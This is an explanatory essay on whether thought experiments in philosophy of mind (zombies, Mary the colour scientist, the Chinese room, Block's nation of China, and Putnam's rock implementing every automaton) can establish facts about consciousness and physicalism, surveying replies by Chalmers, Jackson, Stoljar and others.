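# Do Thought Experiments About Zombies and Minds Tell Us Anything About Reality?

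## Zombies, Mary and the complaint against armchair arguments

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imagined being that is physically identical to a conscious human, particle for particle, but has no conscious experience. It talks, flinches at pinpricks and may even write books about consciousness. Philosophers use zombies to argue about physicalism, the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical, so the physical facts determine all the others. If zombies are possible, even if none exist, two beings could be physically identical yet differ in whether they feel anything, and physicalism would be false.

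Many people distrust armchair arguments of this kind. Nobody has ever examined a zombie. A philosopher describes one, finds that the description seems to make sense, and draws a conclusion about what the universe contains. Critics object that this method works only with descriptions, and that nothing guarantees that a description fits any real system, or even a possible one. The strength of this objection depends on what the argument requires of the description.

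### From imitation men to zombies

In *Zapping the Zombies*, the British philosopher Robert Kirk writes that philosophical zombies would be fully functioning human bodies, the same as ours down to the tiniest neurophysiological detail. The name is misleading because the zombies of Caribbean folklore are corpses that a magician controls like puppets, and they are noticeably different from living people.

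The idea of zombies is older than the name. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, Kirk starts its history with René Descartes, who came close to it but thought that no mere mechanism could use language creatively or cope with arbitrary situations, so a human body without a mind would soon be recognizable by its behavior. By the nineteenth century scientists had begun to think that every physical event has a physical cause, including human speech and movement. T. H. Huxley concluded that experience is a by-product of the brain with no effect on what the body does, a view called epiphenomenalism. In 1931 G. F. Stout argued that if epiphenomenalism is true, the whole physical course of history could have run just as it did, with human bodies building bridges, speaking in Parliament and arguing about materialism, without anyone ever experiencing anything. Stout found this incredible,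 and so used an early version of the zombie world as an objection to epiphenomenalism, which treats consciousness as something extra.

Philosophers later used the idea against physicalism. In 1970 Keith Campbell described an "imitation man" whose brain states exactly parallel ours but who feels no pain and sees no colours, and used him to argue against the theory that mental states are brain states. Kirk introduced the word "zombie" in 1974 and used the case against physicalism in general. According to Sepetyi (2021), the argument received little attention until the Australian philosopher David Chalmers revived it in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*. By then Kirk had changed sides, and he now thinks the idea of zombies is incoherent.

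It matters that a zombie is a complete physical duplicate of a conscious person. Many physicalists accept that something could behave like a person, or even share a person's functional organisation, and feel nothing. They cannot accept this of a complete physical duplicate, because on their view a person has nothing beyond the physical.

### The argument in three premises

Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, sets out the argument essentially like this:

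1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, physicalism is false.

The zombie argument concludes that physicalism is false. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and the premises depend on what "conceivable" and "possible" mean.

To a first approximation, something is conceivable if nobody could rule it out a priori, that is, by reasoning alone, without observation. Thinking is enough to rule out two and two making five. No amount of thinking rules out a flying pig; for that one has to go and look. (Chalmers separates several kinds of conceivability, and the differences matter once the argument comes under pressure.)

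"Possible" also needs defining. Something is naturally possible if it could happen under the actual laws of nature. Metaphysical possibility is wider and includes every way things could have been, even ways that would need different laws. Chalmers's example is an object moving faster than a billion metres per second. Such an object is naturally impossible because nothing can outrun light, which travels at about 300 million metres per second. It is still metaphysically possible, since the laws might have been different, and God, if there is one, could presumably have created a universe with a higher speed limit.

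The argument only needs zombies to be possible in the wide sense. Chalmers himself thinks they are probably not naturally possible. He is a dualist, someone who holds that consciousness is a further, nonphysical ingredient of the world, but a dualist can still expect a physical duplicate of you, assembled in this universe, to be conscious. On that view, laws of nature tie experience to brains, and those laws could have been different. So a physicalist can't answer the argument by pointing out that the laws forbid zombies, because a dualist can agree. The physicalist has to hold that zombies are impossible even in the wide sense.

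Saul Kripke imagined God creating the entire physical universe, with every particle in place, and asked whether God then had more work to do to provide for consciousness. Physicalists must say no. But if a zombie world is possible, they are wrong, because God could have made everything physical and stopped, leaving a universe in which nobody felt anything.

Chalmers also gives the argument in a more general form. Let P be the complete physical description of the world, and let Q be a truth about conscious experience, such as "someone is conscious". The three premises then concern the combination "P and not Q". This version doesn't require a zombie, since a physical duplicate of you whose experience of green differed slightly from yours would be enough. The argument takes experience away because physicalism is a claim about our world that allows another possible world to have all of our physics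 plus some ghostly extra experience, but doesn't allow one to have all of our physics and lack some of our experience.

In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers notes that the argument moves from an epistemic claim about what we can conceive, to a modal claim about what is possible, to a metaphysical claim about what our world is like. He regards the last step as relatively uncontroversial, and nearly everyone agrees, though a few philosophers dissent. One proposal is that physical facts suffice for consciousness unless something nonphysical blocks them, so a physicalist could accept that zombies exist in possible worlds with such blockers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this does not help a physicalist who thinks a conscious state is identical to a physical state, since nothing can block a thing from being itself. The main dispute is over whether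 zombies are conceivable and whether that would make them possible. The "two-dimensional" version of the argument is Chalmers's attempt to show that conceivability does support possibility in this case.

### Mary

Another Australian philosopher, Frank Jackson, devised the best-known companion to the zombie thought experiment. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) describes Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to work in a black-and-white room and learns about the world outside from a screen that shows no colour. She studies how the eyes and brain produce sight, and comes to know every physical fact about what happens when people look at ripe tomatoes or the sky. She knows which wavelengths stimulate the retina, and how this leads, through the nervous system, to the vocal cords contracting and the lungs pushing out air, so that someone says "The sky is blue". According to the Internet Encyclopedia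 of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, her knowledge is meant to include completed versions of physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, together with all the causal and functional facts that follow from them. Jackson asks whether she learns anything when she leaves the room and sees colour.

Jackson thought it obvious that Mary learns what it is like to see red. But she already had all the physical information, so he concluded that there is more to know than the physical information, and that physicalism is false.

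Chalmers observes that the Mary and zombie arguments both rest on the claim that the physical truths (P) do not a priori entail the truths about experience (Q), meaning that someone who knew P could not get to Q by reasoning. Mary knows all the physics and reasons perfectly, but still cannot work out what red looks like. Someone who conceives of a zombie accepts all the physics, denies the experience and runs into no contradiction.

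Jackson nonetheless wanted to keep his argument apart from the one about zombies. He wrote that the zombie argument rests on a "disputable modal intuition", because some philosophers sincerely deny that a physical replica of a person could lack consciousness. An intuition here is a judgement about a case that nobody has inferred from a stated argument. Jackson noted that Kirk, who once had this intuition, had come to doubt it, and he wanted premises that opponents would find harder to resist. So an early version of the complaint against zombies came from a dualist. The Mary argument may be open to the same complaint, because the claim that she learns something new about the world is also an intuition, and Jackson's main support for it was that it "seems just obvious".

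### Where physicalists get off

Chalmers sorts physicalists (he usually calls them "materialists") by the premise they deny. Type-A physicalists say that zombies are not truly conceivable. Zombies may seem to make sense at first, but enough reflection would show that they don't. Type-A physicalists usually argue that being conscious is just having certain capacities, such as taking in information, monitoring oneself and reporting on one's own states. A zombie has all those capacities by definition, so it could not lack consciousness. On this view, Mary learns no new fact when she leaves the room, though she may gain an ability.

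Type-B physicalists say that zombies are conceivable but impossible, and they compare consciousness to water. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, because nobody could have worked it out from the concept of water alone. Yet if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else. Type-B physicalists likewise think that consciousness and some physical state are one thing, which we grasp through two unconnected concepts. They say that Mary learns an old fact in a new way.

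Type-A physicalists have to deny what seems plainly true to most people, that after someone has explained all the capacities, the experience still needs explaining. Type-B physicalists, who outnumber them in surveys of philosophers, model the link between brain and experience on the identity of water and H2O. Chalmers argues that the two cases differ, because a reasoner who knew the whole of P could deduce that water is H2O, whereas on the type-B view no one could deduce the facts about consciousness from P. The link between brain and experience would then be a brute fact, unlike any other identity we know of. Type-B physicalists dispute this, some by denying that the facts about water can be deduced either.

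Jackson is now a physicalist. He had always accepted that nonphysical qualia (the felt qualities of experience) would have no physical effects, and so could not have caused him to write his defence of them. In *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, he says he came to see his case for that position as "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense". In his printed retraction, *Postscript on Qualia* (1998), he argues that our opinions about experience have causes, and that we should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best account of those causes requires. The change in Mary when she comes to know what red is like has a purely physical explanation, so he concludes that we should not take her to have learned anything nonphysical.

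Jackson then had to explain why it seems otherwise. When we see something red, he argues in *Mind and Illusion*, we think our experience has a special property, redness. In fact, the experience only represents the object as being a certain way, and a thing can represent a property that nothing has. He thinks a physicalist has to allow that colour experience can be deduced a priori from the physical facts, even if the deduction is far beyond anyone's powers, so he does not take the type-B route.

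By his own account, Jackson was convinced for some time that something had to be wrong with the Mary argument before he knew what it was, so finding the flaw was not what led him to give up dualism. This is a respectable way to think, and most of us treat a clever proof that one equals two the same way. But it will persuade only people who are already as confident as he was that science favours physicalism.

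### Four questions inside the complaint

Part of the complaint about shuffling descriptions does not apply to the zombie argument. Its defenders do not claim that zombies exist, or that anyone could make one under the actual laws of nature, so they can accept that the description fits no real system. They do need it to fit a possible one. The complaint has some force here, but it conflates four questions that can have different answers.

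It is unclear whether the zombie argument describes a definite case, because "physically identical to you" stands in for a full description that nobody has ever written. Daniel Stoljar, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that we probably do not know all the relevant physical facts, in which case we cannot properly conceive of a zombie. Daniel Dennett thinks that philosophers who claim to imagine zombies have underestimated the task and imagined something that violates their own definition. The Mary case raises the same doubt. It is easy to say that she knows everything physical about colour vision, but very hard to picture what knowing all that would be like.

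Even if the case is definite, it may contain a contradiction that we have failed to find. Chalmers wrote in 1996 that he could "discern no contradiction in the description", but he recognised that this does not settle the matter. Kirk believes he has found one. Suppose your brain caused moving pictures on the soles of your feet that matched your visual processing perfectly but never affected it. Your thoughts would not be about those pictures. Kirk argues that anyone who finds zombies conceivable must also find it conceivable that our experiences, like the pictures, cause nothing, and that we then could not think about our experiences, which we plainly do. Chalmers replies that we are acquainted with our experiences in a way that does not depend on their effects. If Kirk is right, he himself missed the contradiction in 1974, though he was the one who named zombies.

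Type-B physicalists can grant that the zombie is a definite case, free of any contradiction that reasoning could uncover, without accepting that zombies are possible. Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin argue that being able to conceive of something in principle does not make it possible. If conscious states are in fact physical states, they say, then any physical duplicate of our world has the same experiences, whatever we can conceive.

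Both arguments depend on a judgement, that a zombie makes sense or that Mary learns something, and these judgements may be unreliable. Compelling judgements have been wrong before, as when it seemed overwhelmingly clear that the earth stands still. The philosopher Brian Loar was tempted to see the arguments against physicalism as rationalisations of an intuition whose force comes from elsewhere. Jackson's appeal to the causes of our opinions raises a similar worry. Such worries can remove the reason for believing that zombies are possible, but they cannot show that zombies are impossible, since an unreliable judgement is sometimes right.

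## What a description of a zombie leaves unspecified

In the sentence "P and not Q", P stands for a description that, for Chalmers, covers the features of every fundamental entity in the universe. Nobody could write that description down, because there are too many particles and physicists have not finished finding out what the fundamental entities are. So a philosopher who tries to conceive of a zombie uses a placeholder for P, roughly "whatever physicists eventually find", and adds that nobody feels anything.

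Placeholders are often harmless. You can imagine a fire that destroys a library's catalogue but spares its books without knowing a single title, because the titles have no bearing on whether the catalogue burned. The zombie argument works only if the blanks in P are similarly irrelevant to whether anyone is conscious. If something in the blanks is relevant, a person who finds "P and not Q" coherent may simply not have grasped what P includes.

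### Which physics?

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel asked which physics physicalists have in mind. Eighteenth-century physics included a "caloric fluid" that nobody now believes in, and today's physics will no doubt change too. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar sets out the resulting problem in *Hempel's Dilemma*. If "physical" means "described by current physics", physicalism is very probably false. Current physics is incomplete, so there is very probably some property that it does not mention and that does not follow from anything it does mention, and physicalism says there is no such property. If "physical" instead means "described by the ideal, final physics", nobody knows what physicalism claims. We can call the final properties F, G and H without knowing what they are, just as someone can talk about the inventor of the zip without knowing who that was.

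The dilemma carries over to zombies. If P comes from today's physics, a world where P is true and nobody is conscious might only lack a physical ingredient we haven't discovered, which wouldn't count against physicalism. If P comes from the final physics, the thinker doesn't know what the imagined world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) raises the possibility that a future physics contains mental items. In that case P might include the statement that someone is conscious, and "P and not Q" would be a contradiction.

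Stoljar thinks the dilemma fails as an objection to physicalism, because neither definition captures what "physical" means. Medieval physicists believed that a thrown stone keeps moving because the thrower gives it impetus, which gradually wears off. Nothing has impetus, so neither current physics nor a true final physics describes it, yet impetus is surely a physical property. So "physical" must mean something like "belonging to a certain kind of theory". He admits that it is very hard to say which kind, and sets that problem aside. This may answer the objection about what "physical" means, but it does not specify P, which has to list the properties our world actually has.

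A bolder response is that current physics is good enough. Bokulich (2011), in *Hempel's Dilemma and domains of physics*, argues that mental processes lie well inside the domains where current theories apply, so future physics will be irrelevant to the mind–body problem. This is plausible if the question is what makes the particles in a brain move as they do. Physics has large gaps, such as what happens inside black holes, but they involve conditions very different from those in brains. However, the argument assumes that anything relevant to experience would also show up in how particles move, which some philosophers deny.

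### The "that's all" clause

Even a finished P would leave open whether anything else exists, because a list of facts doesn't imply that it is complete. "Anna and Ben came to the party" is still true if Carla came as well. Likewise, P is true in a world that has all our physics and some ghosts. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience Physicalism* gives the example of "epiphenomenal ectoplasm", a bit of pure experience that interacts with nothing. Physicalism allows for such worlds, so physicalists can't define it as the view that every physical duplicate of our world is like it in all respects. Jackson's solution was to restrict the definition to *minimal* physical duplicates, which are physically identical to our world and contain nothing else.

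The zombie argument can use the same device. Chalmers lets T be the statement that the world is a minimal one in which P is true (in effect, "and that's all"), and writes PT for P and T together. Suppose Q is a negative truth, such as that nobody has ever had some peculiar kind of headache. Then "P and not Q" is true in a world with our physics plus a ghost with that headache, but such a world doesn't threaten physicalism. Adding T excludes the ghost. Extra ghosts can't make a positive truth such as "someone is conscious" false, so Chalmers allows either restricting Q to positive truths or adding T.

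T also excludes the nonphysical "blockers" that some philosophers use to reconcile physicalism with zombies, since a blocker is something beyond P. A physicalist who relies on blockers can therefore accept that "P and not Q" is possible but deny that "PT and not Q" is. However, if physicalism concerns only minimal duplicates, it comes out true of a world where brains produce consciousness only because no blocker happens to exist. Many people feel that it should not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as unsettled.

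T is also only as clear as P. T is the claim that nothing exists beyond what P describes, so a thinker who doesn't know what P describes doesn't know what T excludes.

### Bare and rich duplicates

In *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness*, Frankish draws a related distinction between two meanings of "physical duplicate". A bare duplicate of you has all your physical properties and no others. A rich duplicate also has whatever normally accompanies those properties because of laws of nature that could have been different. A zombie has to be a bare duplicate. Frankish compares conceiving of one to imagining duplicate fire that does not burn, or duplicate cyanide that is not poisonous, which we can do only if we are willing to let the background laws vary.

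People can easily talk past each other here. Someone who says "obviously an exact copy of me would be conscious" may have a rich duplicate in mind, and a dualist can agree about that one. Only a verdict about the bare duplicate separates the two sides. Frankish suspects that laypeople often take physicalism to be the view that mental states *depend* on physical states, when it is the stronger view that they *are* physical states. (He also wonders whether the word "duplicate" nudges survey participants towards the rich reading.)

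The fire and cyanide examples fit the zombie argument only loosely. The physics of fire predicts burning, so to get fire that doesn't burn you have to change the physical laws. Chalmers's P rules this out because it requires mass, charge and the rest to stand in the same causal and lawlike relations as they do here. Fire burns and cyanide kills in any world where P is true. The only laws that can still vary are any laws that connect experience to physics. Type-A physicalists, who deny that zombies are really conceivable, will say that there are no such laws, and that subtracting consciousness while keeping P is like subtracting the burning from a flame while keeping all of its physics. So the instruction "imagine a bare duplicate" is clear about what to leave out only if we already know which properties are physical, and the dispute is about whether consciousness is one of them.

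### What physics says about matter

A more radical worry is that even the final physics might leave something out. The rules of chess specify how a bishop moves, but not whether it is made of wood or ivory. Bertrand Russell thought physics was like this. He wrote that it gives us equations for how things change, but that "physics is silent" about what it is that changes. Physics describes mass, for example, as a tendency to accelerate in certain ways under certain forces, and charge as a tendency to attract and repel. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* uses the name "structuralism about physics" for the view that physics describes the structure of the world and how that structure changes, but not what, if anything, lies underneath. Philosophers call the supposed underlying properties "quiddities".

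If there are quiddities, "physical" is ambiguous. It can mean the properties that physical theory tells us about, or it can mean all the properties that ordinary physical objects such as rocks have, including any that physical theory misses. "Physically identical to you" then has two readings as well. Some other property might play the role that mass plays here, and Chalmers calls it "schmass". A being with schmass in place of mass would match you in every equation and differ from you underneath. (Whether P would be true of such a being depends on what the word "mass" refers to.)

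Russellian monism holds that quiddities, the properties underlying mass and charge, also make up consciousness, at least in part. In one version, quiddities are themselves very simple experiences. In another, they are not experiences but make up experience when arranged in the right way. Either way, the Russellian monist can say that philosophers who find zombies conceivable have confused two creatures. A *structural* zombie shares your structure but lacks consciousness, and it may be possible. A *full* zombie would share your quiddities too, which on this view is impossible because your consciousness consists of them. The Russellian monist can also say that Mary never had all the physical information, because her black-and-white lessons taught her only structure.

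Chalmers accepts that his argument cannot rule this out, so he revises the conclusion to "materialism is false or Russellian monism is true". He adds that Russellian monism may count as a form of physicalism, though one so close to dualism that many physicalists will not want it. This is a considerable concession, because the best-known defender of the zombie argument agrees that "P and not Q" might leave out what matters.

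The escape route also has problems. Nobody has a good account of how quiddities could combine into an experience of blue. Any arrangement of them seems possible without anyone seeing blue, which looks like the zombie intuition again, now applied to quiddities. It is also unclear what a *physical* quiddity could be. One candidate is solidity as John Locke understood it, the property that underlies a body's resistance to other bodies. But Mary could apparently learn all about solidity in her room and still not know what red looks like. Russellian monists can reply that scientific language may be unable to convey some truths about quiddities. Other philosophers reject quiddities and think that the world consists only of structure. If they are right, P leaves no quiddities unspecified, and structural zombies are the only kind of zombie.

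### Slugs on a mosaic

Stoljar's book *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006) offers a reply that does not require a theory of what is missing. He starts from three claims that cannot all be true, which Conscious Entities' *Ignorance is the answer* (2006) summarizes as follows: there are truths about experience; every truth about experience follows from some non-experiential truth (one that is not about experience); and not every truth about experience follows from a non-experiential truth. Stoljar rejects the third. He thinks we find it plausible because we are ignorant of some non-experiential truths, including the ones relevant to experience.

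A review of *Ignorance and Imagination* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retells Daniel Stoljar's fable about slugs. They live on a mosaic made of triangular tiles and tiles shaped like slices of pie, and some of the slices form circles. The slugs can detect triangles and circles but not slices. Their philosophers correctly conclude that facts about circles must depend on facts about other things. But triangles are the only other things they know of, and they are baffled because no arrangement of triangles seems to settle where the circles are.

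Suppose a slug now tries to conceive of a world with all the same non-circular tiles and no circles. It can do this easily, and the world it conceives of is possible, but it has kept only the triangles fixed. If it had kept the slices in place too, the circles would have been there. Stoljar thinks we are in the same position when we try to conceive of a zombie. We fix only the physical facts we know about and call them "all the physical facts", but the argument requires us to fix the unknown ones too.

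Stoljar claims less than the philosopher Colin McGinn, who thinks that humans can never learn the missing facts, and less than Russellian monists, who think those facts concern quiddities. He says only that some relevant fact is missing, and that this is enough to make the main arguments unpersuasive. Closer to Truth's *Stoljar's Epistemic View and Non-Standard Physicalism* quotes a later formulation of his view, that there is no persuasive "here and now" argument that physicalism and consciousness are incompatible.

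He supports this with two precedents. Descartes had no notion of computation when he denied that a mere mechanism could use language creatively. The twentieth-century philosopher C. D. Broad did not know how quantum theory explains chemical bonds when he argued that the chemical facts were something beyond the physical facts. In both cases, later thinkers who had the missing knowledge easily saw the connection.

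### Does the argument need the details?

Defenders of the zombie argument can reply that it needs only the general character of P, not the details. Chalmers argues that the concepts of physics all concern structure and dynamics, and that new discoveries are unlikely to change this. Zombies would then be incoherent only if structure and dynamics were conceptually linked to experience. He thinks the only remotely tenable candidate for such a link is the type-A idea that our concepts of experience are really concepts of what a state does, and he rejects that idea. If he is right, the details missing from P would not matter to the argument, like the titles in the library.

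This works fairly well against Hempel's dilemma. A new particle or a corrected equation would be more structure, and it is hard to see how that alone could help. Stoljar even concedes that the Mary argument could do without the word "physical". If the argument succeeds, it shows that facts about experience don't follow from *any* facts of another kind, whatever physicists call them. A zombie argument could use the same wording. It then wouldn't matter if a future physics included mental items, because they would not count as part of P.

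But this broader argument has to cover every non-experiential truth, including kinds that nobody has thought of, and those are the truths Stoljar says we may be missing. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks that even unknown non-experiential facts would be objective and open to anyone, while experience belongs to a single point of view, so it is hard to see how knowing more of these facts could make zombies inconceivable. Stoljar answers that someone who grasps facts of both kinds might see the connection, as anyone who understands "John is a number" and "John is not in pain" sees that the first guarantees the second. The reviewer is not persuaded, and the example does seem weak. It shows how a fact can rule out pain, but we need to understand how a fact could guarantee that pain is present.

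The precedents are more troubling for the defender, because Descartes and Broad also trusted their grasp of the general character of the physical. But using language and forming chemical bonds are things that systems *do*, so it is unsurprising that more knowledge of structure and dynamics explained them. Anyone who agrees with Chalmers that experience is a different sort of thing can set the precedents aside, though a type-A physicalist would object that they are assuming what they need to prove.

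Chalmers can also press Stoljar to say what sort of truth is missing. If it concerns structure, the general reply covers it, and if it doesn't, Chalmers counts the view as Russellian monism, which his conclusion already allows for. This argument depends on a clear line between what is structural and what isn't. Stoljar objects that it seems overambitious to try to express what physicists say about mass, energy and electrons using only the vocabulary of logic, mathematics, causes and laws. If "structure" is broad enough to include everything in current physics, it is less obvious that experience could never follow from it, but if it is narrower, it is less obvious that physics, now or in the future, is only about structure. Chalmers says that new science is unlikely to break the pattern. He may well be right, but this is a prediction about future physics that reasoning alone cannot establish.

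## When a program describes a physical system

Nobody can write out the physical description that the zombie argument relies on, but people can write out a computer program in full, because it is a finite list of rules for turning some symbols into others. A thought experiment that describes a mind as a program can therefore describe it completely. But the rules are only about symbols, so something has to determine which physical events, in a brain, a computer or a room full of paper, count as those symbols.

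### The Chinese room

The best-known thought experiment of this kind comes from the American philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines sitting in a locked room while people outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he uses a rule book in English to work out which shapes to hand back for the shapes he receives. Unknown to him, the sheets contain stories and questions about them. In one story, a waiter brings a man a burnt hamburger and the man storms out without paying, and the question is whether he ate it. Searle's replies are as good as a native speaker's, though he knows only which shapes to return for which others.

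Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in three premises:

1. Programs are formal. They pick out symbols by shape and never by meaning.
2. Minds have content. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Form is not sufficient for content.

He rejects the view he calls "strong AI", that anything that runs the right program must have a mind, whatever it is made of. He concludes that running a program is not sufficient for having a mind. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards the brain as a machine, and he leaves open whether something made of silicon could think.

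The third premise does most of the work, and the room is there to support it. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, Searle would understand Chinese, since he runs it. (Paul and Patricia Churchland parodied this step with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and decides that light can't be electromagnetic.)

Many critics agree that he wouldn't understand Chinese but say that he is only part of a larger system that does, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. This is called the systems reply. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. Everything in the system would then be in him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so neither would the system.

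That last step doesn't follow. Something inside a person can be in a mental state that the person isn't in, just as a baby can be asleep inside a pregnant woman who is awake. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a similar reply by the philosopher David Cole. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers are not Searle's, because his height, memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand them is weak evidence that no one does.

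Searle considered a version of this in 1980, in which one subsystem in his head understands English and another understands Chinese. He replied that the Chinese subsystem has nothing remotely like his grasp of English. The only reason to credit it with understanding, he said, is that it produces the right answers, and whether right answers show understanding is the point in dispute. He is right that the systems reply gives no positive reason to believe in a second mind, but it doesn't need to, because his argument requires that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and the thought experiment makes it obvious only that the man doesn't.

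### The nation of China

Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), had already described a stranger arrangement. His target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes, whatever it is made of. In a simple version of this view, mental states are the states in a machine table, and Block's illustration is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents:

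| | Machine is in state 1 | Machine is in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| You insert a nickel (5 cents) | Nothing comes out; go to state 2 | A Coke comes out; go to state 1 |
| You insert a dime (10 cents) | A Coke comes out; stay in state 1 | A Coke and a nickel come out; go to state 1 |

The table defines the two states only by their relations to the coins, the Cokes and each other, so they can be positions of a lever or voltages in a chip.

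Suppose a much bigger table describes you, with nerve signals in place of coins and Cokes. Block imagines that the government of China persuades its billion citizens to carry out this table for an hour. Satellites display a letter, visible to everyone, that gives the current state. Each citizen has a two-way radio and a simple job, such as "if the letter is G and input 17 arrives, send output 191 and change the letter to M". The radios connect the population to an artificial body, which behaves as you would. If functionalism is true, the whole system has your mental states, including your pains. Block thinks there is at least a prima facie doubt about whether it feels anything.

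He doesn't treat this doubt as conclusive. Grey tissue doesn't look like something that could have experiences either, and we set that doubt aside only because we know that we have brains and have experiences. We have no such evidence for the nation of China. Its body winces because its designers set out to copy your winces, so the wincing is poor evidence of pain.

In many retellings, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's, each citizen plays the part of a neuron, and the citizens phone one another in the pattern in which the neurons of someone in pain trigger one another. In Block's original, each citizen carries out one square of the table, and a square need not correspond to any part of a brain. The two versions describe quite different kinds of systems.

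### How a rock runs a program

Searle and Block both stipulate that their systems run a program. On a natural account, this means that the system's physical states correspond to the program's formal states and cause one another as the program's rules specify. If the program goes from state A to state B, a physical state that corresponds to A must cause one that corresponds to B.

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this account is far too generous. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, works through his argument. Start with a very simple automaton, an abstract machine defined only by its states and the rules for moving between them. This one takes no input and alternates between A and B for ever. Now take a rock and watch it for four minutes. Radiation from its surroundings keeps altering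 it slightly, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Let s1 cover all the states it is in during the first minute, s2 those of the second, and so on. Then let "s1 or s3" stand for A, and "s2 or s4" stand for B:

| Minute | State of the rock | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | A |
| 2 | s2 | B |
| 3 | s3 | A |
| 4 | s4 | B |

The rock has gone through the states A, B, A, B. Putnam adds that the laws of nature and the rock's surroundings determined each change, so each state caused the next and the rock has run the automaton.

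The rock could just as well have run a different program. If s1 and s4 both count as A, s2 as B and s3 as C, the rock runs an automaton that goes through the states A, B, C, A. With enough minutes, the method works for any automaton that takes no input, however complicated. So if running the right program is enough for having a mind, rocks have minds, and anyone who finds that absurd has to give up the idea that running the right program is enough.

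Searle (1990) makes a similar argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. He claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He thinks this result reflects a deeper point, that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". We might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but nothing functions as a chair until someone uses it as one. In the same way, he says, a voltage is a symbol only for someone who treats it as a symbol. He accepts that a stricter definition of computation could probably stop walls from running WordStar, but says the deeper point would still hold.

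### What the rock would have done

Putnam's matching works only after the fact. Anyone who knows what the rock did can write down such a matching for any automaton. The matching leaves out what the rock *would* have done if things had gone differently, and Chalmers argues that running a program requires the right behaviour in those cases too. If a cloud had passed over in the second minute, the rock might have entered a state that corresponds to no state of the automaton. And if the automaton has a rule that takes C to D, something in the rock has to correspond to that rule even if C never comes up. Putnam has matched the rock only to the record of a single run, which Chalmers calls a trace. Block made the same demand in 1978, when he wrote that a system's organisation depends on what it would have done with other inputs or in other states.

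Chalmers himself shows that this doesn't exclude the rock. Suppose the rock contains a clock (a part that reliably goes through a fixed sequence whatever happens around it) and a dial (a part that stays at whatever setting it has). With the dial at 1, the clock's sequence can stand for the run that actually takes place. With the dial at 2, the same sequence can stand for a run that starts from a state the first run missed, and so on until every state is covered. All the "would have" statements are then true. He concludes that an automaton without inputs has too little structure to describe a mind, because it never does one thing rather than another.

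It is harder for a simple device to count as a machine with inputs. The Coke machine in state 1 has to respond differently to a nickel and a dime, whereas a clock ticks on regardless of coins. But adding a record of every input the device has ever received gets around this. Each history of inputs then leaves the device in a different physical state, and that state can stand for whatever the table prescribes after that history. This has an odd consequence for two machines that output zero whatever number you give them, one without checking anything and the other only after checking whether the number is prime. If you give the first machine a dial and a record of its inputs, then by this definition it runs the prime-checking program.

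Chalmers blocks the trick by requiring separate parts. On his final account, the formal state is a list of values, each value belongs to a different region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the rules specify. Suppose an automaton has two cells, each containing 0 or 1, and at every step each cell takes the other's value. It goes from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and back again. By Putnam's method, the rock can run this as easily as it ran A, B, A, B. Chalmers's stricter standard requires one region of the rock to act as the left cell and another as the right. It also requires that if the left region had been in its 1-state in the first minute, with the right region as it was, the right region would have been in its 1-state in the second minute instead of its 0-state, but the two halves of a rock don't copy each other like this.

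Cheating is still possible in principle if every part records the previous state of every other part. But a three-part system of this kind triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original size, too big to exist in our universe. Chalmers still thinks a correct definition would exclude such a system, and admits that his doesn't. Thought experiments can use systems that don't fit in our universe, so these are counterexamples if the right program is supposed to guarantee a mind in every possible world, but they can be ignored if it only guarantees one under our laws of nature.

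### One device, several computations

This is a good answer to the rock and wall examples, because whether a system has parts that would affect one another in a specified way is a fact about the system, and anyone can be wrong about it. It also strengthens the systems reply. The marks on paper in the Chinese room have a causal organisation distinct from that of Searle's brain, so Chalmers would expect two minds there.

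But a system can pass the test for more than one program. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses an electronic gate to argue that computation depends on an observer. The gate outputs +5 volts only when both of its inputs are +5 volts. If +5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND, because its output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes OR, because its output is true whenever at least one input is. Both descriptions correctly predict what the gate would have done with different inputs. The paper concludes that consciousness cannot consist in computational structure alone.

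The example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The two descriptions differ only in which voltage has which name. Under both, one of the four combinations of inputs gives a different output from the other three, and this pattern is a property of the gate itself. A functionalist can say that minds depend on the pattern and the names don't matter.

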